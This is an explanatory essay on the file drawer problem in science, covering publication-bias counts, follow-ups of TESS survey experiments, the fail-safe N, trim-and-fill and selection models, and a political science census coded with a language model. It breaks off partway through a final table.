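# The File Drawer Problem: Unreported Failed Experiments and the Work They Cause Others to Repeat

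## The file drawer problem and the terms it needs

The file drawer problem is the tendency of studies that found nothing to go unreported. A researcher tests an idea, does not find the expected effect, and leaves the data in a drawer. Journals fill up with the studies that worked, so readers get an overly favorable impression of the evidence, and other researchers may spend months repeating failed experiments they had no way of knowing about. Psychologists named the problem, but doctors, biologists and physicists complain of it too. It is one form of *publication bias*, which occurs whenever the outcome of a study affects its chance of publication. The *file drawer* is the set of completed but unreported studies on a question.

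A modest example comes from social psychology. In 2013 Caruso, Vohs, Baxter and Waytz reported that incidental reminders of money made people more favorable to inequality, group-based discrimination and free markets. Doug Rohrer, Hal Pashler and Christine Harris then retested four of these effects with samples large enough to detect a real one. *Do subtle reminders of money change people's political views?* (2015) reports that the reminders made an average difference of 0.03 standard deviations, which is almost nothing. Rohrer, Pashler and Harris later learned that Caruso's team had also found several null effects in the same line of research and had left them unreported.

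This case is an imperfect example of the file drawer problem, because Rohrer's team repeated the work on purpose to check a published claim. The team also doubted that unpublished null results could explain the original findings, which it thought were too strong to be luck. Gelman (2016), in *At this point, even Tom Cruise is skeptical about claims of social priming*, instead suspects that the findings came from the many choices researchers have in processing and coding their data, some of which can lead to a statistically significant result, meaning one that would turn up less than 5% of the time if there were no effect. This problem is related to the file drawer problem, and people often confuse the two. Uri Simonsohn explains on the statistics blog Data Colada that researchers leave out whole studies without significant results in the file drawer problem, and non-significant analyses within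 a study in *p-hacking*.

### Sterling's count and Rosenthal's name

In 1959 the statistician Theodore Sterling counted how many papers using significance tests in four psychology journals had rejected the *null hypothesis*, the assumption that there is no effect. Nearly all had. *Reported Success Rates, Actual Success Rates, and Publication Bias In Psychology* (Schimmack, 2016) compares Sterling's figures with a recount for 1986–87. The share of positive results fell from 99% to 93% in the *Journal of Experimental Psychology* and stayed between 95% and 98% in the other three journals.

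In *Publication Decisions Revisited*, Sterling, Rosenbaum and Weinkam (1995) extended the count to 11 major journals and concluded that practice had not changed in 30 years. Hubbard and Armstrong report their totals in *Publication Bias Against Null Results*. In psychology, 95.6% of the papers that used significance tests rejected the null hypothesis, against a somewhat better but still high 85.4% in the medical journals.

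The name came from the psychologist Robert Rosenthal. *The "file drawer problem" and tolerance for null results* (Rosenthal, 1979) describes an extreme case in which journals contain only the 5% of studies that came out significant by chance, while the other 95%, which found nothing, sit in drawers at the laboratory. Every published finding would then be wrong, and no reader could tell. Rosenthal did not claim that psychology was in that state. To put bounds on the damage, he proposed calculating how many unreported null studies it would take to cancel a combined significant finding, a number now called the *fail-safe N*.

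### Significance, power and belief in one example

Rosenthal's extreme case is easier to judge with some numbers. Suppose a field has 1,000 ideas to test and 100 of them are right. Before anyone runs an experiment, an idea picked at random has a 10% chance of being right, which is its *prior* probability.

Now suppose laboratories test each idea once, with the usual 5% threshold for significance. Of the 900 wrong ideas, 5% will pass by luck, giving 45 *false positives* (also called Type I errors). How many of the 100 right ideas pass depends on the *power* of the experiments, the probability that a study detects an effect that exists. Power rises with sample size and effect size. If it is 80%, the laboratories find 80 of the real effects and miss 20.

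| | Significant result | Null result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea is right | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Idea is wrong | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

The *posterior* probability is the probability a reasonable person gives the idea after seeing the result. For a significant result it is 80 out of 125, or 64%. For a null result it is 20 out of 875, or about 2.3%. A null result from a decent experiment therefore lowers an idea's chance of being true from one in ten to roughly one in forty-four, and most people who knew of it would work on something else. A second laboratory that has not heard about the result still puts the chance at one in ten.

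How much we learn from a null result depends heavily on power. If the same experiments had 20% power, they would find only 20 of the real effects and miss 80. There would be 935 null results, 80 of them wrong, and the posterior after a null result would be 8.6%, barely below the prior. The next researcher would learn very little from a drawer full of such nulls, which counts against the claim that all unreported nulls are a great loss.

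If journals print only the significant results from the table, readers see 125 successes, of which 45 (36%) are wrong. The success rate across all the experiments was 12.5%. In Rosenthal's extreme case, none of the ideas are right, so 50 false positives go into the journals and 950 nulls go into the drawers.

Sterling, Rosenbaum and Weinkam described two separate distortions. The first occurs when many laboratories test the same wrong idea. Each has a 5% chance of a false positive, but if 14 test the idea independently, the chance that at least one gets a significant result is 51%. A reader who sees only that one paper takes the risk of error to be 5% when it was about 50%. The second occurs when the idea is right. Studies that happen to find a small or non-significant effect go unpublished, so the published ones make the effect look bigger than it is.

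The same arithmetic shows why Sterling's percentages cannot be a fair tally of what happens in laboratories. Schimmack writes the expected success rate as

$$SR = h_0 \times 0.05 + (1 - h_0) \times P$$

where $h_0$ is the share of tested ideas that are wrong and $P$ is average power. Grant psychologists the best possible case, in which every idea they test is right. The first term vanishes and the success rate equals the power. A 95% success rate then needs 95% power, and Sterling's team thought 80% already a conservative figure. At 80% power a fifth of the results should be null, even with no wrong ideas at all, so at least 15 percentage points of the published success rate need some other explanation.

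A more direct check came in 2015, when the Open Science Collaboration, a large group of psychologists, repeated 100 published studies, often with bigger samples, and got a significant result in about 35% of them. Some of the repeats may have failed because the new team missed something essential in the original set-up, so 35% is not the true rate either. But for the true rate to be 95%, most of the failures would have to be the fault of the people repeating the studies, which is hard to believe.

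### Null results, negative results and failed runs

Researchers call experiments "failed" for quite different reasons, and the reason determines whether anyone else would want to know about them. In The Biologist's *How to Fail Well*, the biologist Sophien Kamoun reserves the word for experiments that go wrong because of technical hitches or poor methods, and he worries that many students also apply it to experiments that contradict their hypothesis. He puts inconclusive experiments in a separate category and considers them the real disappointment.

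His distinctions correspond fairly well to statisticians' terms. A *failed run* is an experiment that broke down for technical reasons, such as a contaminated sample or a bug in the code, so it provides little evidence about the hypothesis. A *null result* comes from a study that ran properly but did not find the effect it tested for, usually because the result was not statistically significant. A *negative result* is stronger because it is evidence that the effect is absent or that the method does not work. In the worked example, a null result at 80% power comes close to being a negative result, while one at 20% power is inconclusive.

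Surveys tend to blur these distinctions. For the largest recent one, *The state of null results* (2025), Springer Nature questioned 11,069 researchers in 166 countries. It told them that a null result was any outcome that did not confirm the hypothesis, and it treated "negative" and "inconclusive" as synonyms for "null". The survey's percentages therefore mix results that give researchers good reason not to repeat the work with results that don't. The finding that 98% saw some benefit in sharing null results should also be treated with some caution, because respondents chose to answer a survey on the subject and Springer Nature runs journals that accept such results.

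### Three ways a result stays hidden

Failed experiments most often go unreported because the researcher never writes them up. The University of Texas' *Common Misteaks*, a teaching page on statistical errors, describes research in which publication bias mostly took the form of authors not presenting results at conferences and not submitting them to journals. The Springer Nature figures are consistent with this. Of 7,057 respondents who had produced null results, 25% had never shared them in any form and only 30% had ever submitted one to a journal. Among those who thought sharing null results was important but had not done it, 69% expected journals to reject them and 52% did not know which journal to try.

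Of the 2,119 respondents who had submitted a paper based on null results, 58% said a journal had accepted their most recent one and 37% said it had been rejected. People who have never submitted one seem to expect a lower acceptance rate. But researchers probably submit the null results they think are strongest, and the acceptance rate doesn't show how many journals they tried. One Danish medical researcher in the survey spent two years submitting a single paper to a dozen journals, and had to make it sound less negative before one accepted it.

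Rejection and loss of interest often combine to keep a study unpublished. The cardiologist John Hampton described a British example for the James Lind Library in *Therapeutic fashion and publication bias* (2015). In 1980 his team gave patients who had just had a heart attack either a placebo or lorcainide, a drug that suppresses irregular heart rhythms. Doctors assumed at the time that suppressing these rhythms would save lives. The drug did suppress them, but 9 of the 48 patients on it died, compared with 1 of 47 on the placebo. The team had not planned to study deaths and attributed the difference to chance. *The Lancet* and then two or three cardiology journals promptly rejected the paper. The manufacturer dropped the drug for commercial reasons, and everyone forgot about the trial. It was published in 1993, after the team had put "publication bias" in the title.

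By then large trials of other drugs of this kind had shown that they increased deaths. Hampton thinks his data would have strengthened the early warning, though he admits that nobody can know whether lorcainide or chance caused the deaths in his trial. The missing result was an unwelcome side finding that the researchers had dismissed before any editor saw it. The trial was not strictly null, since its main measure came out significant.

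The third way is for the holder to conceal the result on purpose. Salud y Fármacos' *Ensayos Clínicos* quotes a newspaper report, which cites the company's internal documents, that the results of "Study 15", a trial of the antipsychotic quetiapine, were never published or shared with doctors. That evidence is second-hand, but rival research teams also have reasons to let competitors repeat a failed experiment. In the Springer Nature survey, 9% of the people who wanted to share null results but had not done so said that their institution or funder did not permit it.

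### A distorted record and repeated work

Hidden results do two kinds of harm. The first is a distorted published record, which has worried statisticians since Sterling. It biases *meta-analysis*, which pools many studies to get one better estimate, because the available studies are a biased selection. It also blocks correction, because a second false positive can be published as a successful replication while the null results that would expose it stay unpublished.

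The second is repeated work, the main concern of what follows. Some repetition is useful. Rohrer's team repeated the money experiments to find out whether the claim was true, and the answer was worth having. *Wasteful duplication* means repeating a failed experiment that the researcher would have skipped had they known the first result. The worst version happens in a *dead end*, a line of research that cannot succeed, whether or not anyone knows this yet. An American materials scientist told Springer Nature of having published data showing that one area of research on removing sulphur from coal was sustained only by false positives. Work in that area mostly stopped, and the paper then attracted few citations because nobody was still working there to cite it.

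It is much harder to establish how much duplication happens than to show that it happens. In the same survey, 11% of respondents said that someone else's null result had led them to cancel planned research, and 22% said they had changed their plans to avoid a repeat. These answers rely on memory and cover only the null results that respondents had heard about. The cost estimate in circulation is even weaker evidence. Hudson Reuss (2025), in *The state of null results*, the publisher's announcement of the survey, says that Europe wastes an estimated €26 billion a year on unpublished research. The white paper attributes "up to" that sum to duplicated work caused by lack of access to existing data as well as to null results. Its source is a European Commission study on the cost of badly shared research data in general, so the share due to unreported failures could be large or small.

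## Following funded studies to see which ones are published

Counts of published papers, like Sterling's, show that journals contain too many successes, but they can't show whether researchers shelved the other studies or journals rejected them. The best evidence starts with a complete list of studies, drawn up before anyone knew the results, and tracks what happened to each one. This shows how many were never published, and whether that was because the author never wrote a paper, never submitted it, or had it rejected.

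Such lists are rare in the social sciences. Some investigators have instead compared journal articles with dissertations and conference papers, but those may be weaker work, so a difference in results could reflect quality. One team followed every study that a single university's human-subjects committee had approved over two years, and found that researchers never submitted most of the completed studies to a journal. Those studies also varied in quality. Investigators needed a list of studies that had all already passed some test of quality, and a funding programme had one.

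### The TESS experiments, 2002 to 2012

Time-sharing Experiments for the Social Sciences (TESS), a programme funded by the US National Science Foundation, runs survey experiments that researchers propose. Other scholars review the proposals, and the programme accepted about 23% of them between 2010 and 2014. A survey firm puts each accepted experiment to a representative sample of American adults. A typical experiment gives randomly chosen respondents different versions of a question or an image and compares their answers.

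Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014), in *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*, tried to find out what had happened to each of the 249 experiments that TESS ran between 2002 and 2012. They searched for papers online, read every manuscript they found, and emailed the researchers behind more than 100 studies for which their search had found nothing. They excluded seven studies that had become book chapters and 21 whose fate or results they could not establish, which left 221.

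The unpublished studies in this group are hard to dismiss as bad research, because all of them passed peer review before the data were collected. Nearly all used the same survey firm and the same kind of sample. TESS also requires adequate statistical power, so a null result from one of its studies is usually worth knowing about.

The team sorted the studies by what the researchers said they had found. A result was "strong" if the tests supported all or most of the hypotheses, "null" if they supported few or none, and "mixed" otherwise. The team did not reanalyze the data, partly because the proposals were not public and it is hard for an outsider to tell which analysis a researcher had intended. The researchers' own view of the result would also decide whether they wrote a paper.

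| Fate of the study | Null | Mixed | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never written up | 31 | 10 | 4 |
| Written up, not published | 7 | 32 | 31 |
| Published | 10 | 40 | 56 |
| Total | 48 | 82 | 91 |

About 21% of the null results were published, compared with 49% of the mixed results and 62% of the strong ones. Experiments with null results made up 22% of the total but only 9% of those published.

Researchers never wrote up 31 of the 48 null results (65%), compared with 4 of the 91 strong ones, so most of the unpublished null results never reached an editor. Among the studies that were written up, null and strong results were published at similar rates, 10 of 17 (59%) and 56 of 87 (64%). If researchers had written up null results as often as strong ones, and 59% of those papers had still been published, the publication gap would have shrunk from 41 percentage points to about 5. The difference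 in writing up remained after the team allowed for the researchers' publication records, their disciplines and the year of the study.

The team found no significant link between result and publication among papers that had been written up, but this is weak evidence that no link exists. The comparison includes only 17 null papers, so the test had little power and could have missed a real disadvantage of 20 points for null papers. The row "written up, not published" also mixes papers that journals had rejected with papers that nobody had sent to a journal.

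### Why authors stopped

Franco and colleagues also had 26 detailed emails from researchers who got null results and wrote no paper. Fifteen said they had dropped the project because null results had no chance of publication, even when they found the result interesting. One called the finding interesting but cited "the discipline's strong preference for p < .05". Another nine had given the study lower priority and turned to other work, though some still meant to return to it.

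The remaining two cases are the most troubling. The researchers' experiments "didn't work out", and they later published papers supporting their original hypotheses with data from smaller convenience samples (people who were easy to recruit). In each case, the literature lacks a null result and contains a positive claim that the researcher's own better experiment had failed to support.

Researchers expected to behave this way long before TESS existed. *Are Null Results Becoming an Endangered Species in Marketing?* (Hubbard and Armstrong, 1992) describes a 1975 survey in which the psychologist Anthony Greenwald asked 36 authors from the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* what they would do after a first full test of a hypothesis. On average, they put the chance of submitting the result for publication at 59% if it was significant and 6% if it was null. They put the chance of running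 the experiment again, in the same or a modified form, at 36% after a significant result and 62% after a null one.

Greenwald's figures are the stated intentions of 36 people who published in one journal, and people may not do what they say they intend. The TESS researchers wrote up 35% of their null results, rather more than those figures would suggest. But they had won a competition to get their data, which gave them more reason than most researchers to write it up.

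### The same programme a few years later

Philip Moniz, James Druckman and Jeremy Freese repeated the exercise for later TESS studies and published the results in 2025 as *The file drawer problem in social science survey experiments*. According to the abstract, researchers still fail to write up insignificant results, but this tendency is "substantially smaller" than in the previous decade. The abstract gives no numbers. The figures below come from a December 2023 working paper, *Knowledge Production Processes*, and may differ from those in the final article.

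In the summer of 2020, the team surveyed people who had applied to TESS between October 2012 and January 2018, including those it had turned down. Everyone had therefore had at least two years to write something. The team received answers about 544 of 794 proposals. TESS had funded 107 of these. For another 268, the applicants had been turned down but had collected and analyzed data anyway, mostly from cheap online panels. The team asked separately about writing a paper and submitting it, two steps that the 2014 study could not distinguish.

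| Fate of the study | Funded, significant (61) | Funded, null (46) | Declined, significant (171) | Declined, null (97) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never written up | 8% | 28% | 13% | 41% |
| Written up, never submitted | 0% | 15% | 7% | 13% |
| Submitted, not published | 16% | 11% | 22% | 9% |
| Published | 75% | 46% | 57% | 36% |
| Published, as a share of those submitted | 82% | 81% | 72% | 80% |

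Among the funded studies, 46% of null results were published, up from 21% in the earlier group. The share of null results that researchers never wrote up fell from 65% to 28%. The gap in publication rates between significant and null results narrowed from 41 points to about 30. Moniz and colleagues think the open science movement and the publicity around the 2014 study both helped.

Part of the improvement may come from how the two teams sorted results. The later team had no "mixed" category and asked only whether the main hypothesis had come out significant, so some studies that would have counted as mixed in the earlier group must have counted as null in the later one. Null results made up 43% of the later group, compared with 22% of the earlier one. Because researchers had written up most of their mixed results, this change alone would make the record look better.

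As a rough correction, suppose half of the 82 mixed studies from the earlier group had been null and half significant, with the same spread of outcomes in each half. Null results would then have made up 40% of that group. Authors would have left 40% of those results unwritten, and the publication gap would have been 24 points, no wider than in the later group. The even split probably understates how often the earlier authors left null results unwritten, because the mixed results closest to null were presumably the least likely to become papers. Still, the correction suggests that authors have become more willing to write up null results, while the evidence that the publication gap has narrowed is fairly weak.

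Declined applicants left 41% of their null results unwritten, compared with 28% for funded applicants. With groups of this size the difference could be chance, but it fits the idea that people more readily abandon data that cost them little. If so, the TESS figures understate the problem in ordinary survey research, as Franco and colleagues had predicted.

### How much editors and reviewers add

Journals treated the submitted papers from funded studies almost identically, accepting 82% of the significant ones and 81% of the null ones. The working paper suggests that journals may even have favored null results from the declined applicants, because only 9% of those null studies were submitted but not published, against 22% of the significant ones. But those percentages are shares of all the declined applicants' studies, including the many null ones that were never submitted. Of the papers these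 applicants did submit, journals accepted 80% of the null ones and 72% of the significant ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Older studies suggest that editors did once favor positive findings. Hubbard and Armstrong describe a 1986 survey of counseling psychologists by Allan Coursol and Edwin Wagner that found bias in both submission and acceptance. The psychologists had submitted 82% of their positive findings and 43% of their neutral or negative ones. Journals had accepted 80% of the positive submissions and only half of the others, though the figure for the others rests on 28 papers. In a 1982 experiment, Atkinson, Furlong and Wampold asked 101 consulting editors of two psychology journals to judge a manuscript that came in three versions, differing only in level of statistical significance. The editors were more than three times as likely to reject the versions that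 fell short of significance.

That experiment has an advantage over the TESS studies because it held everything but the result constant. Authors who expect a hostile reception will submit only their best null results, and if those do as well as the average significant paper, the comparison could miss a real prejudice against null results. Moniz and colleagues accept that unwritten papers might have fared worse than the ones they could observe. But the experiment is over 40 years old, and it tested what editors did with one invented submission.

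In *Unpacking p-Hacking and Publication Bias*, Brodeur, Carrell and colleagues (2023) obtained confidential records of submissions to the *Journal of Human Resources*, a selective economics journal, from 2013 to 2018. They took all the accepted papers and a sample of the rejected ones, and kept those that used experiments or similar methods. They then collected about 20,000 test statistics from the papers' main results tables.

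Without selection on significance, results should not pile up just past the 10% and 5% thresholds. The submitted manuscripts already had such a pile-up. Editors rejected about a third of all submissions without sending them to reviewers, and in the sample these papers had a larger pile-up than the rest. Reviewers, however, gave more favorable recommendations to papers with significant results. These effects roughly canceled out, and the accepted papers looked much like the rejected ones. Peer review as a whole therefore had little effect on the distribution of results, although the reviewers do seem to have been biased.

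Some of the papers in these records had probably been reviewed at another journal first, so earlier editors and reviewers may have helped create the pile-up. The records also can't show whether the pile-up came from shelved null studies or from p-hacking, so Brodeur and colleagues anonymously surveyed economists in the same field. About 30% said that in the past five years they had stopped a study or held back a paper after finding null results. Around half said they had at some point reported only some of the outcomes or analyses they had run.

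Franco and colleagues report that medical studies following registered trials and conference abstracts have consistently found little or no editorial bias against null results. According to their account, most null results went unpublished because researchers thought them not worth publishing.

Most unpublished studies, then, are missing because researchers never submitted them, at least in the fields that investigators have followed closely. Journals still bear some responsibility. Of the 26 TESS researchers who gave reasons, 15 had given up because of what they thought journals wanted. If Coursol and Wagner's figures are right, that belief was once accurate, though journals may have changed since.

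### How far the findings reach

In *It must be very hard to publish null results*, a census of about 100,000 political science articles, Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock (2026) call studies of this type the most direct evidence of selection on significance, but warn that their scope is narrow. TESS is one programme with one method, and political scientists led 113 of the 249 early studies and psychologists another 60. Once TESS accepts a proposal, the survey firm collects the data, and the researcher has little left to do except analyze them and write the paper. A biologist whose experiment fails after a year of work has different reasons for shelving it, so the TESS percentages can't be applied to laboratory research.

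Both TESS teams also relied on researchers to say whether their results were significant. An author who had p-hacked a result would probably report it as significant, so a null study would be counted as a success. In the later survey, about a third of the applications drew no response, and researchers may be less inclined to answer questions about a project they abandoned. The team examined the data and searched for publications from a small random sample of the funded studies whose authors had not replied, and found the same pattern.

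*Beyond Publication Bias* (Hoces de la Guardia, Miguel and colleagues, 2026), a set of preliminary conference slides, follows randomized trials whose authors had entered their hypotheses in the American Economic Association's registry. After eight or nine years, 58% of the hypotheses had no available result. Of the results that were available, 64% were null, so these authors were not simply hiding null results. The percentages count hypotheses, and one trial can have many, so a published paper may still leave some of its registered hypotheses unreported.

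The team then contacted authors at random to see what would get them to report the missing results. An encouraging email with a blank form produced no additional results. A form that the team had already filled in with the closest results it could find raised the share of hypotheses with a result by about 6 percentage points, and adding an offer of research assistance or $1,500 made no difference. About two-thirds of the newly reported results were null, almost the same proportion as before, whereas in Rosenthal's extreme case almost all the results in the file drawer would be null. Most of the missing results were never reported, however, and the authors who withheld them may have had more reason to do so.

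Authors also explained why 653 hypotheses from 48 trials were missing. About 55% were missing because the trial had never run properly or had produced no usable data, not because a null result had been shelved. For another 20%, the authors had the data but had not yet done the analysis, and for 19% they thought the sample was too small to show anything.

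## Estimating hidden results from the published record

Most fields have nothing like the TESS list. Nobody knows how many laboratories have tested a given idea in ecology or cell biology, so researchers have to use the published studies to estimate how much is missing. Every method relies on an assumption about the hidden studies, and the estimate can change a great deal under a different assumption.

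### The fail-safe N

Rosenthal's fail-safe N is calculated using only the *z-score* of each published study, which is the study's result divided by its standard error. If there is no effect, z-scores average 0 and 5% of them exceed 1.645.

To combine $k$ independent studies, a reviewer adds up their z-scores to get $S$ and divides by $\sqrt{k}$, because the sum of $k$ chance results typically strays from zero by about that much. Now suppose another $N$ studies are sitting in drawers, with z-scores that average zero. They add nothing to the sum but increase the number of studies, so the combined score drops to $S/\sqrt{k+N}$. The fail-safe N is the number that brings this score down to 1.645:

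$$\frac{S}{\sqrt{k+N}} = 1.645 \quad\text{so}\quad N = \frac{S^2}{2.706} - k$$

If ten published studies each have a z-score of 2, the scores sum to 20 and the combined score is 6.3, which chance alone would produce less than once in a billion times. The fail-safe N is 400/2.706 − 10, or about 138. Rosenthal suggested trusting a finding if its fail-safe N reaches $5k + 10$, since he thought it unlikely that there were more than about five unreported studies for each one the reviewer had found. For ten studies the tolerance level is 60, so this finding passes easily.

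### The drawer is a biased sample

The NASA researcher Scargle (1999), in *The "File-Drawer" Problem in Scientific Inference*, objected to the assumption that hidden studies average zero. If there is no effect and only results above 1.645 reach print, the drawer contains whatever remains after someone has taken out the highest scores. All the studies together average 0 and the published 5% average about 2.06, so the other 95% must average

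$$\frac{0 - 0.05 \times 2.06}{0.95} \approx -0.11$$

This looks negligible, but it adds up over dozens of studies. In the ten-study example, using the more exact figure of −0.1085, the equation becomes

$$\frac{20 - 0.1085N}{\sqrt{10+N}} = 1.645$$

and the solution is about 59. To check, 59 hidden studies take 6.4 off the sum and leave 13.6, and 13.6 divided by $\sqrt{69}$ is 1.64. The finding can now withstand fewer than half as many hidden studies as before, and it narrowly misses Rosenthal's level of 60. The statisticians Iyengar and Greenhouse had published a correction of this kind in 1988. According to Scargle, it always gives a smaller number than Rosenthal's formula.

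Scargle's main example is Rosenthal's own extreme case, in which 50 false positives are published and 950 null results stay in file drawers. The 50 published studies have a combined p-value of about $10^{-48}$. Their fail-safe N is about 3,900, 15 times the tolerance level of 260, so a literature made up entirely of false positives passes the test.

The corrected formula gives about 570 for the same case. That is fewer than the 950 studies in the drawers because 570 are enough to bring the combined result to the edge of significance, while all 950 would cancel it completely. But 570 is still well above the tolerance level of 260, so correcting the average doesn't fix the test. The tolerance level allows for about five hidden studies per published one, and in the extreme case there are 19.

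Scargle's correction itself assumes that journals publish only results in the expected direction. If they also published significant results in the opposite direction, the hidden studies of a nonexistent effect would have an average z-score of zero, as Rosenthal supposed. Scargle dismissed this possibility because the published z-scores he had seen did not form a second peak on the negative side.

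A real effect changes the calculation much more. If the effect gives an average z-score of 1, about 26% of studies score above the threshold. The hidden ones then average about +0.56, and adding any number of them to the ten published studies would not bring the combined score below 5.6. The number of hidden studies needed to cancel a finding therefore depends on whether the finding is true, which is what the reviewer was trying to find out.

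A small number of hidden studies can also create a false finding. Suppose researchers publish every study of a nonexistent effect that points in the expected direction, significant or not, and shelve the rest. Ten published studies would then have an average z-score of 0.8 and a combined score of 2.5, which is significant at the 1% level. Only about ten studies would be hidden. Rosenthal's test would catch this case, because its fail-safe N is only 14.

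Rosenthal's test only helps if people apply the tolerance level, and Scargle's bibliography suggests that they often didn't. In one exchange about ten studies of how people respond to alcohol, both sides took a fail-safe N of 26 as reassuring, although the level for ten studies is 60. A review of 13 thyroid studies seems to have taken a value of 18 as reassuring too, when the level was 75.

### Funnel plots and trim-and-fill

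The fail-safe N ignores the size of the studies and of their effects. A *funnel plot* uses both. Each study is a dot, with its estimated effect on the horizontal axis and its precision on the vertical axis. Large, precise studies cluster near the true effect at the top, and small ones scatter widely at the bottom, so the dots should form a symmetrical upside-down funnel. If small studies with disappointing results have gone unpublished, one of the bottom corners will be empty. Judging this by eye is unreliable, and the plot can look quite different depending on the scale of the vertical axis. Formal tests for asymmetry typically have low power.

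*Trim and Fill* (Duval and Tweedie, 2000) uses the funnel plot to correct the average effect for missing studies. The analyst estimates the center of the funnel, counts how many studies on the crowded side have no counterpart on the other, removes them, and estimates the center again. The count usually settles after two or three rounds. The analyst then puts the removed studies back, adds a mirror image of each on the other side, and recalculates the average effect. This works if the missing studies are the ones with the lowest estimates and the complete funnel would have been symmetrical.

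Duval and Tweedie applied their trim-and-fill method to 19 experiments in which researchers told teachers that certain pupils, in fact chosen at random, were about to make great intellectual progress. The published studies showed a gain of 0.089 standard deviations on a later IQ test. By their estimate, three studies were missing, and adding these reduced the gain to 0.027. The estimate of three had a standard error of 2.9, so there may be none missing. An earlier method had given estimates of 0, 59 or 82 missing studies for the same data.

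Their second example was a set of 13 trials comparing quinine with newer drugs for severe malaria. Patients on quinine had about 1.6 times the odds of dying. After the method added six studies, this fell to about 1.1, and the difference was no longer significant. With the same model of the data, the three versions of the estimator put the number of missing trials at 0, 6 and 12, so the conclusion of a medical review could depend on which version the analyst chose. In simulations where no studies were missing, the estimators still reported between half a study and two studies missing on average. Duval and Tweedie recommended the method for checking how sensitive a conclusion is to missing studies, not for discovering what those studies contained.

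A funnel plot can also be lopsided for reasons unrelated to publication. Small studies may involve different kinds of people from large ones, or the way researchers measure the effect may tilt the plot. In the teacher experiments, the researcher who collected the studies had linked the size of the effect to how credible the teachers found the false information. If the smaller studies happened to use more credible set-ups, the plot would be lopsided even with no results missing.

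In Dynamic Ecology's *What if publication bias isn't that?* (2026), the ecologist Jeremy Fox took two of the most asymmetrical plots from a collection of 467 ecological meta-analyses and colored in the results from one or two especially productive laboratories. He thinks the asymmetry comes from those laboratories, whose average effects differ from everyone else's. His examples show that the plot alone isn't enough to tell whether a study is missing or a laboratory is unusual. But he judged only two plots, by eye, so the examples don't show how common the problem is.

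Fox also doubts that the results that go missing are usually null. He cites a 2003 study in which Julia Koricheva asked people who had written ecology theses in Finland and Sweden why some of their chapters had never been published. They mostly blamed a lack of time or a change of topic, and null results were no more common in those chapters than in the published ones. Fox concludes that there is no point in estimating how many null studies are hidden.

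The TESS experiments count against going quite that far, but his doubts fit the economics trials that Hoces de la Guardia and colleagues followed. A correction that assumes selection on significance could be about right for survey experiments and badly wrong for ecology theses. When results go missing at random, the published average is still roughly correct, but the next researcher still can't see the missing failures.

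### Estimating the filter itself

A more flexible approach is a *selection model*, which estimates how the chance of publication changes with a study's z-score. *External anchors reveal target-population effects hidden by published clinical-trial evidence* (2026) proves that published trials can show how much likelier a strong result is to appear than a weak one, but that the underlying rate of publication has to come from a registry. A simple one-sided publication filter was enough for the clinical literatures the paper analyzed, which supports Scargle's decision to ignore results in the opposite direction.

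Any estimate of the number of hidden studies depends heavily on the share of significant results that were published. Suppose a reader finds 60 significant results and 40 null ones, and a selection model suggests that significant results are ten times as likely to be published. If every significant result was published, then one in ten null results was, and 360 studies are hidden. If only half of the significant results were published, then one in twenty null results was, and 820 studies are hidden, even though the published record is the same.

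### A census of political science

In February 2026 Briggs and colleagues tried to measure selection across political science. The Institute for Replication has issued their work as a discussion paper. They obtained the full text of 101,475 articles published in 156 political science journals between 2010 and 2024, and used a language model, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, to extract information from each. Of these articles, 39,820 used statistics to measure the uncertainty of their results.

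The team classified each statistical article by its abstract, which contains the results the authors chose to emphasize. Counting every p-value would not show what a paper claims, because a typical paper contains dozens of tests, including some where the author hopes to find no effect. The model recorded whether each abstract mentioned a finding in support of some effect, a failure to find one, or both.

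To check GPT-5 mini, the team took one article from each journal for each five-year period. Two trained graduate students and GPT-5, a larger and more expensive model, read each article. If all three agreed, the team accepted their answer as correct. If not, one of the professors decided without knowing who had given which answer. The team then scored GPT-5 mini and the students against these answers. Both rarely reported a feature that was absent, but GPT-5 mini found more of the features that were present than the students did, by about 17 percentage points (plausible range 2 to 35).

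This check is more careful than most, but it probably makes the model look a little better than it is, because a larger model from the same company helped set the correct answers. Briggs and colleagues admit that an error shared by all three readers would count as correct. The 17 points are also an average over everything the team coded, from research methods to pre-registration (publishing a plan before collecting data), so they don't show how well the model spots null results in particular.

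| Statistical articles | Number | Any significant result in abstract | Any null result in abstract | Only null results in abstract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 39,820 | 94% | 18% | 1.7% |
| 2010–2014 | 8,392 | 92% | 17% | 1.8% |
| 2015–2019 | 14,660 | 94% | 17% | 1.6% |
| 2020–2024 | 16,768 | 95% | 19% | 1.7% |
| Experiments | 5,227 | 95% | 28% | 3.1% |
| Pre-registered | 1,098 | 93% | 39% | 6.3% |

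Fewer than 2% of the abstracts, about 680 papers in 15 years, mentioned only null results. Only 0.42% contained a negative result in the strict sense, a claim to have ruled out an effect large enough to matter.

The share of null-only papers hardly moved over the period, even though pre-registration became much more common. Pre-registered papers were more than three times as likely to be null-only, but the researchers who choose to pre-register may have been more willing to report null results anyway. Even among pre-registered papers, 93% of abstracts included a significant result. In an early count in psychology, 96% of ordinary articles had significant results, compared with 44% of registered reports, which journals accept before the results exist. The *Journal of Experimental Political Science* was the outlier in political science, with 13% of its statistical articles null-only.

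### From abstracts to an estimate of selection

Whether 1.7% is too low depends on how many null results political scientists get. Briggs and colleagues estimated this with the formula Schimmack used for psychology. They took average power to be 25%, a figure from earlier work by some of the same researchers, and assumed that three-quarters of the hypotheses political scientists test are correct. The expected share of significant results is then 0.25 × 0.05 + 0.75 × 0.25, or 20%, and the other 80% of tests should be null. Nobody knows the true share of correct hypotheses, but three-quarters is generous, and a lower share would mean even more null results.

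If each study has five independent main tests, the chance that all five are null is $0.8^5$, or about 33%. Out of 1,000 studies, 328 would have only null results and 672 would have at least one significant result. The team assumed that all 672 are published with a significant result in the abstract. Null-only papers make up about 1.8% of published abstracts that report any result, so about 12 of the 328 must have been published as null-only papers. A null-only study therefore has about a 3.8% chance of being published as one, compared with a 100% chance of publication for the others, a ratio of about 26 to 1.

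The gap is wider for individual results. If none of a study's five results is significant, each has less than a 1% chance of reaching a published abstract. The team therefore concludes that significant results are 10 to 100 times more likely to reach print than null ones. As in a selection model, these figures are relative. If only half of the 672 studies reached print, the chance for the others would also be halved.

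The assumption of five tests matters more than it might seem. The table below, calculated with the team's equations, shows the chance that a study with only null results is published as a null-only paper, for other numbers of tests and shares of null results.

| Share of tests that are null | 1 test per study | 5 tests | 10 tests |
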